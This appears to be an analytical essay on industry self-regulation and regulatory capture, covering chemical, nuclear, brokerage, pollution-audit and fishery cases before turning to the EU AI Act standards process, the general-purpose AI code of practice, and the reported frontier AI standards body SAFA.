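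The chemical distributors, who buy chemicals from manufacturers and deliver them to customers, had one of the tougher programmes. According to Nash, their association ended the memberships of three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and later those of nine more for refusing an on-site inspection. The distributors had a commercial reason to accept outside checks, because Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check their distributors. A distributor with many suppliers therefore faced many different audits, and a single shared one was less trouble.

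The shared audit established only that a distributor had written procedures, such as one for unloading hazardous chemicals. Some manufacturers wanted more, so they negotiated a second kind of inspection that described how workers actually unloaded the trucks. A group of eighteen manufacturers paid for these inspections, so the money came from companies that needed accurate information about a distributor rather than from the distributor itself.

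Expelling the worst polluters can lower a programme's average emissions without reducing total pollution. Suppose eight members emit 50 tonnes a year each and two emit 300. If the programme expels those two, its members' average falls from 100 tonnes to 50, but the ten firms together still emit 1,000 tonnes. The threat of expulsion reduces pollution only if firms cut their emissions to avoid it.

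Government inspectors can supply some of the pressure that a trade association lacks. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites that had told the government they would police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a bad record kept it less often, so self-regulation worked worst where improvement was most needed. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

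### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

Nuclear power provides the favourable case. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams, which include engineers from other utilities, to inspect each plant, and it shows chief executives how their plants compare. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The title refers to the utilities' shared fear that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

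King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, give several reasons why the institute may have worked better than Responsible Care. Far fewer companies were involved, so each could watch the others. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a careful operator had less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. Most importantly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could close a plant. The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

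It is hard to tell how much the institute improved safety. Every operator belonged to it, so researchers have no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the institute. The arrangement would also be hard to copy in an industry of 1,500 competing firms whose accidents are mostly small and local.

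### The brokers' authority and the commission above it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, is reportedly the model for SAFA, the AI standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan. FINRA is a private self-regulatory organisation, which the industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members. It took its present form in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. A firm that sells securities to the public must generally belong, so it cannot escape discipline by resigning, as a chemical company could. FINRA can fine its members, expel firms and bar people from the business. Its board must have more governors from outside the industry than from within it. Firms elect some of the industry governors, with seats set aside for small, medium-sized and large firms.

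The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has wide powers over FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and can add or delete rules itself. It inspects FINRA's work. A broker whom FINRA has punished can appeal to the commission, which may reduce or cancel the penalty. As a last resort, the commission can remove FINRA's officers or withdraw its registration.

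Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, examined the records of every financial adviser registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

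Their definition of misconduct includes settled complaints, and a firm may sometimes pay a small sum to end a complaint it could have won. That would inflate the 7%, though it can't easily explain why the same people keep reappearing. FINRA's own economists had also found, in 2015, that an adviser's published record helped to predict future harm to investors. FINRA has since tightened its rules, and from 2022 it could require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside, so that customers who win a claim are more likely to be paid.

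Customers with a complaint usually cannot sue, because their contracts require arbitration under FINRA's procedure. A computer draws up a random list of possible arbitrators, and each side strikes out some names and ranks the rest. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, a separate study of about 9,000 cases by Egan, Matvos and Seru, found that some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry and others customers, and that those who favoured the industry were 40% more likely to be chosen.

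An invented example shows how equal rights can produce this result. Suppose the list has ten names, five friendly to each side, and each side may strike four. The firm has been through many arbitrations and strikes four of the five arbitrators who favour customers. The customer doesn't recognise any of the names, so strikes four at random. On average, three arbitrators who favour the industry remain and only 0.6 who favour customers, a ratio of five to one. Egan and colleagues add that arbitrators who want work have a reason to become friendlier to firms, because firms, unlike customers, know their records.

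FINRA draws up the list of arbitrators at random, gives both sides the same number of strikes and publishes arbitrators' past awards. But a firm with a hundred cases still gains more from studying those awards than a customer with one, because it can use what it learns in every case. Egan and colleagues suggest giving both sides less say in choosing arbitrators.

Arbitrators can also delete complaints from an adviser's public record. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, studied thousands of deletion requests and found that advisers whose requests succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. FINRA calls deletion an extraordinary remedy for cases such as false complaints, but requests often went unopposed. A customer who had already accepted a settlement had no reason to attend. An adviser could also bring the claim against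 the firm that employed him, which might also want the record cleared.

FINRA proposed a reform in 2020, withdrew it the next year after criticism, and won the commission's approval for a stricter version in 2023. If a request to erase a complaint was not already decided in a customer's case, three specially trained arbitrators now decide it. FINRA picks them at random from a special list, the adviser and the firm can no longer strike any of them, and all three must agree to erase the complaint. State regulators receive notice and can take part, so someone now has a reason to oppose the request. The reform came long after investors' lawyers began to complain, but a purely private body would not have needed the commission's approval.

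### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting plants pay for an independent audit since 1996, under a court order. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution from the plant's chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution board. Until recently, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

An auditor whom a plant chooses and pays can lose money by reporting honestly. Suppose the auditor earns $1,000 a year from the plant and expects to keep it as a client for ten years if its owner stays happy. Reporting a violation may cost the auditor $10,000. If the board has a 1% chance of discovering a false report, and would then withdraw the auditor's licence, worth $200,000, the expected cost of lying is only $2,000. If somebody else assigns the auditor and rechecks one report in five, the auditor no longer gains by pleasing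 the plant, and the expected cost of lying rises to $40,000.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such a change with the board in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and chose 233 by lottery for a new two-year system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was higher than what plants usually paid. Staff from engineering colleges revisited plants to repeat about a fifth of the measurements as back-checks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

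Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

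The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical difference between a reading and the average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the board rarely punished modest violations but could close a plant for an extreme one.

Because the researchers chose the treated plants by lottery, this is much stronger evidence of cause than the comparisons of chemical companies. It doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, since the treated plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment, the higher fee and back-checks all at once. The reform also depended on a regulator that could shut plants. The board adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

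In another Gujarat experiment, published in 2018, the same researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants. This raised compliance only slightly and did less than changing whom the auditor had to please. They think the board's inspectors already knew where to find the worst offenders, so the extra visits mostly went to plants that the board would not have punished.

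### Objections to fishery certificates

The plant-pays arrangement that failed in Gujarat is common in voluntary certification. The Marine Stewardship Council, a charity that the conservation group WWF and the food company Unilever set up in 1997, owns the blue label on sustainable seafood. It writes the standard, and each fishery hires and pays a private certifier to score its fish stock, its effect on the ecosystem and its management. To pass, a fishery must average at least 80 out of 100 in each area and score no lower than 60 on any question. A separate organisation accredits the certifiers and checks their work. The council earns royalties from companies that use the label, so its income rises as shops sell more certified fish.

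Anyone who took part in a Marine Stewardship Council fishery assessment can object before the certificate is final, and an independent adjudicator hears the case. Claire Christian and colleagues (2013), in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, counted 19 such objections and found that the fishery failed to get its certificate in only one case. They concluded that the standard's loose wording let certifiers and adjudicators interpret it generously, and that the label might be misleading shoppers. Some of the researchers worked for groups that had filed objections.

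Two of the council's scientists, Nicolás Gutiérrez and David Agnew, replied in the same journal that objections improve assessments even when the fishery passes. For example, a certifier may lower a score or make the fishery promise more research as a condition of its certificate. That is a fair answer to the count of one in 19, which treats every other objection as a failure.

The count has other weaknesses. Fisheries that expect to fail may never apply for a full assessment, in which case a low refusal rate would be a good sign. Objections are also hard to win, because the adjudicator asks whether the certifier's decision was reasonable and does not rescore the fishery. A certifier's score of 80 may stand even where most scientists would give 75, so an impartial adjudicator could still uphold many generous certificates. The appeals alone therefore cannot show whether certifiers favour the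 fisheries that pay them. A better test would have scientists with no client score the same fisheries afresh, as the engineering colleges did with chimneys.

### Weak results without capture

Disappointing results alone do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Responsible Care's weak results have a plausible explanation that does not involve capture. American antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other, and an association funded by its members' fees loses money when it drives them away. Firms that had joined to avoid scrutiny could therefore get away with doing very little, even if nobody had skewed the codes in their favor.

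King and Lenox point to another cause. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation, and its trade association can protect that reputation by improving public opinion, whether or not pollution falls. This poor incentive existed before anyone wrote the codes.

The innocent explanation may still be wrong, since the emissions figures would be the same either way. The Chemical Manufacturers Association began as a lobby against harmful regulation, and Nash suggests that codes like Responsible Care function mainly to deflect regulation. If the association's leaders knew that Responsible Care would change little and used it to stop a law that would have changed a lot, that would look much more like capture, but of the legislature more than of the code.

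Investigators can learn more from how a standards body responded to a known problem than from the wording of the standard or the harm it caused. Suppose a clause in a robot standard leads to more injuries than its authors expected. If the committee had no money for tests and tightened the stopping-time limit when injury reports arrived, it made a mistake. If manufacturers saw those reports and then voted down free tests by an independent laboratory, the case for capture is much stronger.

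The same reasoning applies to FINRA's arbitrators. Firms clearly meant to choose friendly ones, but customers also had the right to choose. Whether the system was captured depends on why FINRA kept it. Its members may have resisted a change that would have made them lose more cases, or letting both sides choose may have seemed fair. The study of 9,000 cases doesn't show which.

The written standard in Gujarat was strict and nobody had changed it, but the auditors mostly erred in favor of the plants paying them, and their readings bunched just under the legal limit. Incompetence doesn't explain this pattern, because incompetent auditors with faulty instruments would also have reported some clean plants as dirty.

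## The standards and code of practice written for the EU AI Act

Most companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will assess their own compliance with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The standards for doing so were still in draft in February 2026, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had a strict legal limit to measure factories against. High-risk systems include some of the software that employers, schools, courts and operators of critical infrastructure use. Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act and their own code of practice.

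### How the detail reached a committee

The Act describes the duties of providers of high-risk AI systems in broad terms. A provider must reduce risks to an "acceptable" level and look for biases in its training data, but the Act sets no threshold for either. In May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It wanted the standards to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The two bodies accepted, and the Commission issued an amended request in 2025. A provider that follows the resulting harmonised standards will have a presumption of conformity.

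Suppose a company sells software that shortlists 30 of every 100 male applicants for a job and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. The software might fail a standard that sets a maximum gap, but pass unchanged under one that instead requires the company to measure the gap, consider remedies and record its reasons. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, gives a similar warning in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. He says a company could "tick all the boxes" and still cause harm.

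Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as the flammability of toys. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes the dilemma that critics see in extending them to fundamental rights. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions alone, but participants with conflicting interests may be unable to agree.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who write the drafts by consensus in five working groups. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote. Normally the committee then deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a second, formal vote. Larger countries' votes count for more. Each national body works out its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members, and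 its delegates must present that position even if they disagree with it.

Four organisations represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. They receive EU money and can take part in the discussions but have no vote. The Commission assesses the finished standard, which gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

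### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee. It added people whose involvement was clear from others' posts, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people in total.

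| Who they represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most of the European firms had only one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

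The secretariat of JTC 21 did not answer the Observatory's request for a list of participants, but the European Commission answered its questions. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It said that civil society had many more experts on JTC 21 than on committees for other safety laws. It also said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the Observatory had missed at least 57.

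If the total was exactly 200 and none of the 57 missing members worked for companies or consultancies, the combined share would fall from 55% to 39%. If all of them did, it would rise to 68%. The Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. This is doubtful, because consultants can win business by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants have less to gain.

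A year later, by contrast, the European Commission stated that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. The Commission did not define "independents". If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had described themselves that way, the share of people counted as outside companies and consultancies would have risen from 45% to 62% with no change in membership. The full results are behind a login, so outsiders cannot check how the group classified people.

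### Heads and votes

The figure of 55% is well above ANSI's one-third limit for safety committees, but ANSI's rules do not bind European bodies. ANSI's limit also applies to the people who approve a standard, whereas JTC 21's experts write the text and national bodies approve it. The companies would fall into more than one category, since they include testing firms and medical device makers as well as AI developers.

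A large company's share of the experts on a committee can understate or overstate its influence. A company that sends one expert through each of ten national bodies to a committee of 200 supplies 5% of the experts but can help shape ten national positions. If it sent all ten through Germany, it would still supply 5% but could help shape only Germany's position.

Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told the Observatory that a company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. She had seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. Another expert described people from seven countries making the same point in a meeting, which looked like consensus even though "they all have the same line manager".

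The few national bodies that publish their members' names also have many members from industry. Companies made up more than half of the French mirror committee and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one, while civil society had 2 of the 89 members in Britain. Under the 2022 regulation, Britain cannot block a standard that the Commission requested. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They could not change their country's position, though one expert said that a delegate can influence others by how they abstain or by asking a well-timed question. None of this shows that a country voted differently because of who sat on its committee.

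### A dispute over risk

The large companies lost at least one dispute. ISO and IEC had already published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its use of AI. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committees told the Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard to use it for the Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject.

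The international standard was a problem because it covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. According to one expert, companies could have used the international definition of "risk" to balance people's rights against profit. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that JTC 21's standard was the first of the requested standards to reach a public enquiry.

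The companies supplied the editor and the first text, but this was not enough, because the Commission could refuse to recognise the result. The argument still delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that the companies wanted the delay, which can save money for a provider that faces costly duties.

Delays across JTC 21's work helped to postpone the law's high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these duties apply only once standards and other support were ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the final version moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of them had been due to apply from August 2026. Small companies also gained time, and the postponement doesn't show that anybody stalled on purpose. The Commission blamed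 the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, which is plausible for a new and difficult subject.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions, so she can question the Commission about standards but has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private. The Observatory complained to her in July 2025 that the Commission had not made the process transparent, accountable or balanced. She opened an inquiry with her letter of 26 September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

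She also challenged the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for how the standards bodies worked. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must subject work on them to "detailed monitoring".

The European Commission accepted that duty in its reply of February 2026. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. About a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission could not say how many of the experts worked for industry. The committee's platform records only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

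The Commission also opposed opening up the process. It argued that the court's ruling on public access did not extend to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It said publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. The Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

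That is a good reason not to copy the rules for expert groups in full, but it doesn't justify keeping experts' employers secret. ANSI entitles interested parties to know each voting member's affiliation and still has plenty of industry members. In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule against sharing working documents with outsiders. They also pointed out that the public enquiry was open to all, and that JTC 21 had a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

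The Commission had some evidence against the claim that companies ran everything. The organisation for small businesses chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a trade union representative has led the inclusiveness group since it began. The EU also gives the four interest organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year, though this has to cover all their work on standards, not just AI.

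The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, said that the Commission had clarified its role but that important questions about transparency remained. The court had not decided whether the public interest might require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal powers to demand more openness. Her notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), announced that she had asked the Commission to act, though she cannot force it to comply.

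### What the experts said

Mélanie Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts for her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). She found that people from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could afford it, while academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part. This fits Olson's prediction about who participates, and it suggests that even an equal number of seats would not give academics and civil society an equal part in the drafting.

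Her findings also suggest that a standard can be weak without companies having made it so. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to finish quickly. Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. She warned that JTC 21's main standard on trustworthy AI might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. If a standard for hiring software only required companies to "address bias appropriately", it would suit a company that wanted few obligations, but it might equally come from a committee that could not agree on a numerical limit on bias.

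Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses of AI, where the requirements could be more precise. This would make it easier to tell whether a standard demanded too little. It would also require more committees, which large companies could staff more easily than anyone else unless smaller organisations received more money.

### A faster procedure

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. The committee would deal with comments from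 the enquiry in the next version.

Working group members outside the small group lost much of their chance to shape the text, though they could still comment on it at the end. National bodies lost a second vote on each approved draft. The public lost the most. Suppose a disability organisation points out during the enquiry that a test for biased hiring software ignores disabled applicants. If enough national bodies approve the draft anyway, the first edition will contain the faulty test, and companies can follow it until the committee publishes a correction. The organisation can prevent this only by persuading national bodies to vote against the whole standard.

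Choosing people who were already active probably helped the organisations that had the resources to take part. It also saved time, because newcomers would have had to learn the drafts. CEN and CENELEC said that they had consulted the four interest organisations. The Commission supported the measures and, as a further safeguard, planned to assess each requested standard before the enquiry. However, ETUC reports that a working group had already set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the risk management standard sooner.

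### Should the Commission write the rules?

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, think private bodies should not make some of these decisions. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their two-track plan. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would continue to write standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would issue "common specifications", after an open and public process, where affected people's interests directly conflict with the provider's or where the need to protect them is politically controversial.

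The Act already allows the European Commission to adopt common specifications in some circumstances, such as when standards arrive late or do too little for fundamental rights. Yeung therefore saw an opportunity when JTC 21 was going to miss its August 2025 deadline. In February 2026 the Commission had no plan to take it. It valued standards as a reflection of current technical knowledge and of agreement between industry and society, and preferred to fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if it assessed the finished standards and found that they fell short.

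Common specifications would not remove the shortage of expertise. If JTC 21 was late because too few people understood the subject, the Commission would have to recruit from the same small pool. The boundary between the tracks is also unclear. An emergency-stop standard for a robot belongs in the first track because it sets a minimum level of safety, but it also belongs in the second because workers' interests conflict with the manufacturer's. Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria.

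A more basic objection is that companies can lobby the Commission too. The code of practice for general-purpose models provides some evidence on this, because the Commission organised the drafting itself.

### The code of practice

The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They began in September 2024, and according to Euronews (2025) about 1,000 participants could give feedback through plenary sessions and workshops. Signing is voluntary, but a provider can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act.

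Participants did not have equal access to the drafters. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that model providers attended their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and vote for their favourites. The Commission's AI Office, which was in charge, normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or send written comments during a meeting.

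Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints could be accurate, because the developers had fewer people in the general meetings but much better access outside them. There was a reason to hold separate workshops with developers, since the experts needed to know how the companies built and tested their models. That doesn't explain why, according to the Observatory's sources, the organisers never circulated minutes of those workshops as they had promised.

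The Observatory identified several changes between the second draft, of December 2024, and the third, of March 2025:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Carry out due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
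| Use of a model to infringe copyright | Prohibit it | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Industry had asked for some of this. Google and Microsoft had argued, in identical words, for moving discrimination to the list of optional risks. In their lobby papers, they also objected to the copyright measures, which they said would force companies to prove their own compliance. The identical wording suggests coordination, though both companies might have copied it from a trade association.

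The match between the requests and the changes makes industry influence likely, but it does not establish what persuaded the drafters. The Observatory obtained papers that the companies had sent to national governments, so they show what the companies wanted rather than what the drafters read. The drafters may also have had a legal reason. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and discrimination can also come from quite simple software. (An American government letter against the code cannot explain the third draft, because reports of it date from late April.)

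The companies could also refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened to do so, and a civil society participant told the Observatory that a code without the companies' signatures would be a waste of resources. The drafters therefore had a reason to compromise even on requests they thought were wrong. JTC 21 has less reason to fear a refusal, because the Act's high-risk duties apply whether or not a provider follows the standards.

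Some of the changes lasted into the final code of July 2025. Discrimination is not among the four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess, although they must still consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for others. The code also contains no separate duty to check third-party datasets. However, it requires signatories to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use and to build in safeguards against infringing output. Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused.

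The two groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, which led the consortium, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the think tank CEPS, also in the consortium, had several large technology companies as paying members. People who dealt with the consultants said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written contributions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the Ombudsman in June 2025. A professor of public management told them that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

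### How much of Carpenter's test this meets

The Act provides a better model of the public interest than most private committees do, because it names health, safety and fundamental rights as what it protects. It only partly meets the first requirement, because people can still disagree about how large a gap in hiring rates between groups is acceptable.

Nobody can yet show that the JTC 21 standards shifted away from the public interest, because that would require comparing the finished texts with the Act. In the dispute over risk, the text moved towards the public interest. The code did move from its second draft towards what companies had requested, but that draft was only a proposal, and some of its demands may have gone further than the Act allowed.

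The evidence of action and intent is also better for the code than for JTC 21. The lobby papers record what Google and Microsoft wanted, and the third draft followed soon afterwards. The evidence for JTC 21 comes mainly from interviews, several of them anonymous, conducted by an organisation that campaigns against corporate influence. Yackee found that losers are more likely to report capture, which is a reason to treat these interviews with caution, although Gornet's separate interviews support the claim about unequal resources. In both cases the record supports a finding of influence but not yet one of capture.

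## The frontier developers' own standards body and outside assessors

In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write safety standards through their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). All three are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. SAFA would reportedly have no public authority above it, whereas in the European Union the European Commission decides whether a standard counts under the AI Act.

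### What is confirmed and what is only reported

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee the body, which would be modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. It would test new models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before being released in the United States.

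Hassabis discussed the plan beforehand with virtually every major AI company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios he hoped the body would be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the Treasury Secretary had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The Securities and Exchange Commission would have supervised the new body, as it supervises FINRA (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

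On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Most other known details come from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information. Its 24 September article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, says that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) repeats the account in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but notes that her publication had not verified it.

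李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on a Chinese financial news site, summarizes the same report in more detail. According to this summary, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself.

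The group was also considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but that nobody had formally contacted some of the others.

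As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch or published a charter, member list or draft standard. The reported design may have changed, or the plan may have stalled.

### Who would make which rules

Ostrom's seven kinds of rule help to show which parts of the design are still missing.

| Question and kind of rule | Proposal of July 2026 | SAFA as reported in September 2026 |
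|---|---|---|
| Who joins? (boundary) | Any developer whose model meets the "frontier" benchmarks | Undecided |
| Which models count as "frontier"? (scope) | The body decides, using benchmarks it updates | The body decides, using its own benchmarks |
| Who runs it? (position) | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Names under discussion, but no reported rule for choosing them |
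| Who qualifies auditors? (position) | The body helps to develop a market in outside auditors | The body certifies them |
| What must developers do? (choice) | Submit models for review, at first voluntarily | Carry out their earlier promises, in ways still to be settled |
| What must they reveal? (information) | Technical details of each model | Safety and security incidents |
| Who decides, and by what vote? (aggregation) | Not stated | Not reported |
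| Who pays, and what are the penalties? (payoff) | Mostly industry pays; later, a model that fails cannot enter the US market | Funding not reported; no enforcement powers set out |

The voting rule matters most for assessing capture, but nobody outside the working group seems to know what it is. The founders would have much less power with three of nine board seats than if each held a veto.

The definition of "frontier" could hurt a smaller competitor by including it or by excluding it. Suppose the founders' best models score between 85 and 90 on SAFA's benchmarks, the competitor's model scores 75, and each review costs a developer $20 million. If SAFA sets the threshold at 70, the competitor must pay a bill that the founders would hardly notice. If SAFA sets it at 80, the competitor avoids the bill but loses the status of a frontier lab, which Hassabis expects to carry "significant prestige".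 Customers might then insist on buying from a company with that status.

There could be a sound safety reason for either threshold. Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, are reportedly not expected to face the first round of evaluations, although they might later. That would save them money, but it would also exempt models that nobody can recall after release. SAFA could reduce suspicion by publishing its reasons for a threshold before anyone knows which models it will cover.

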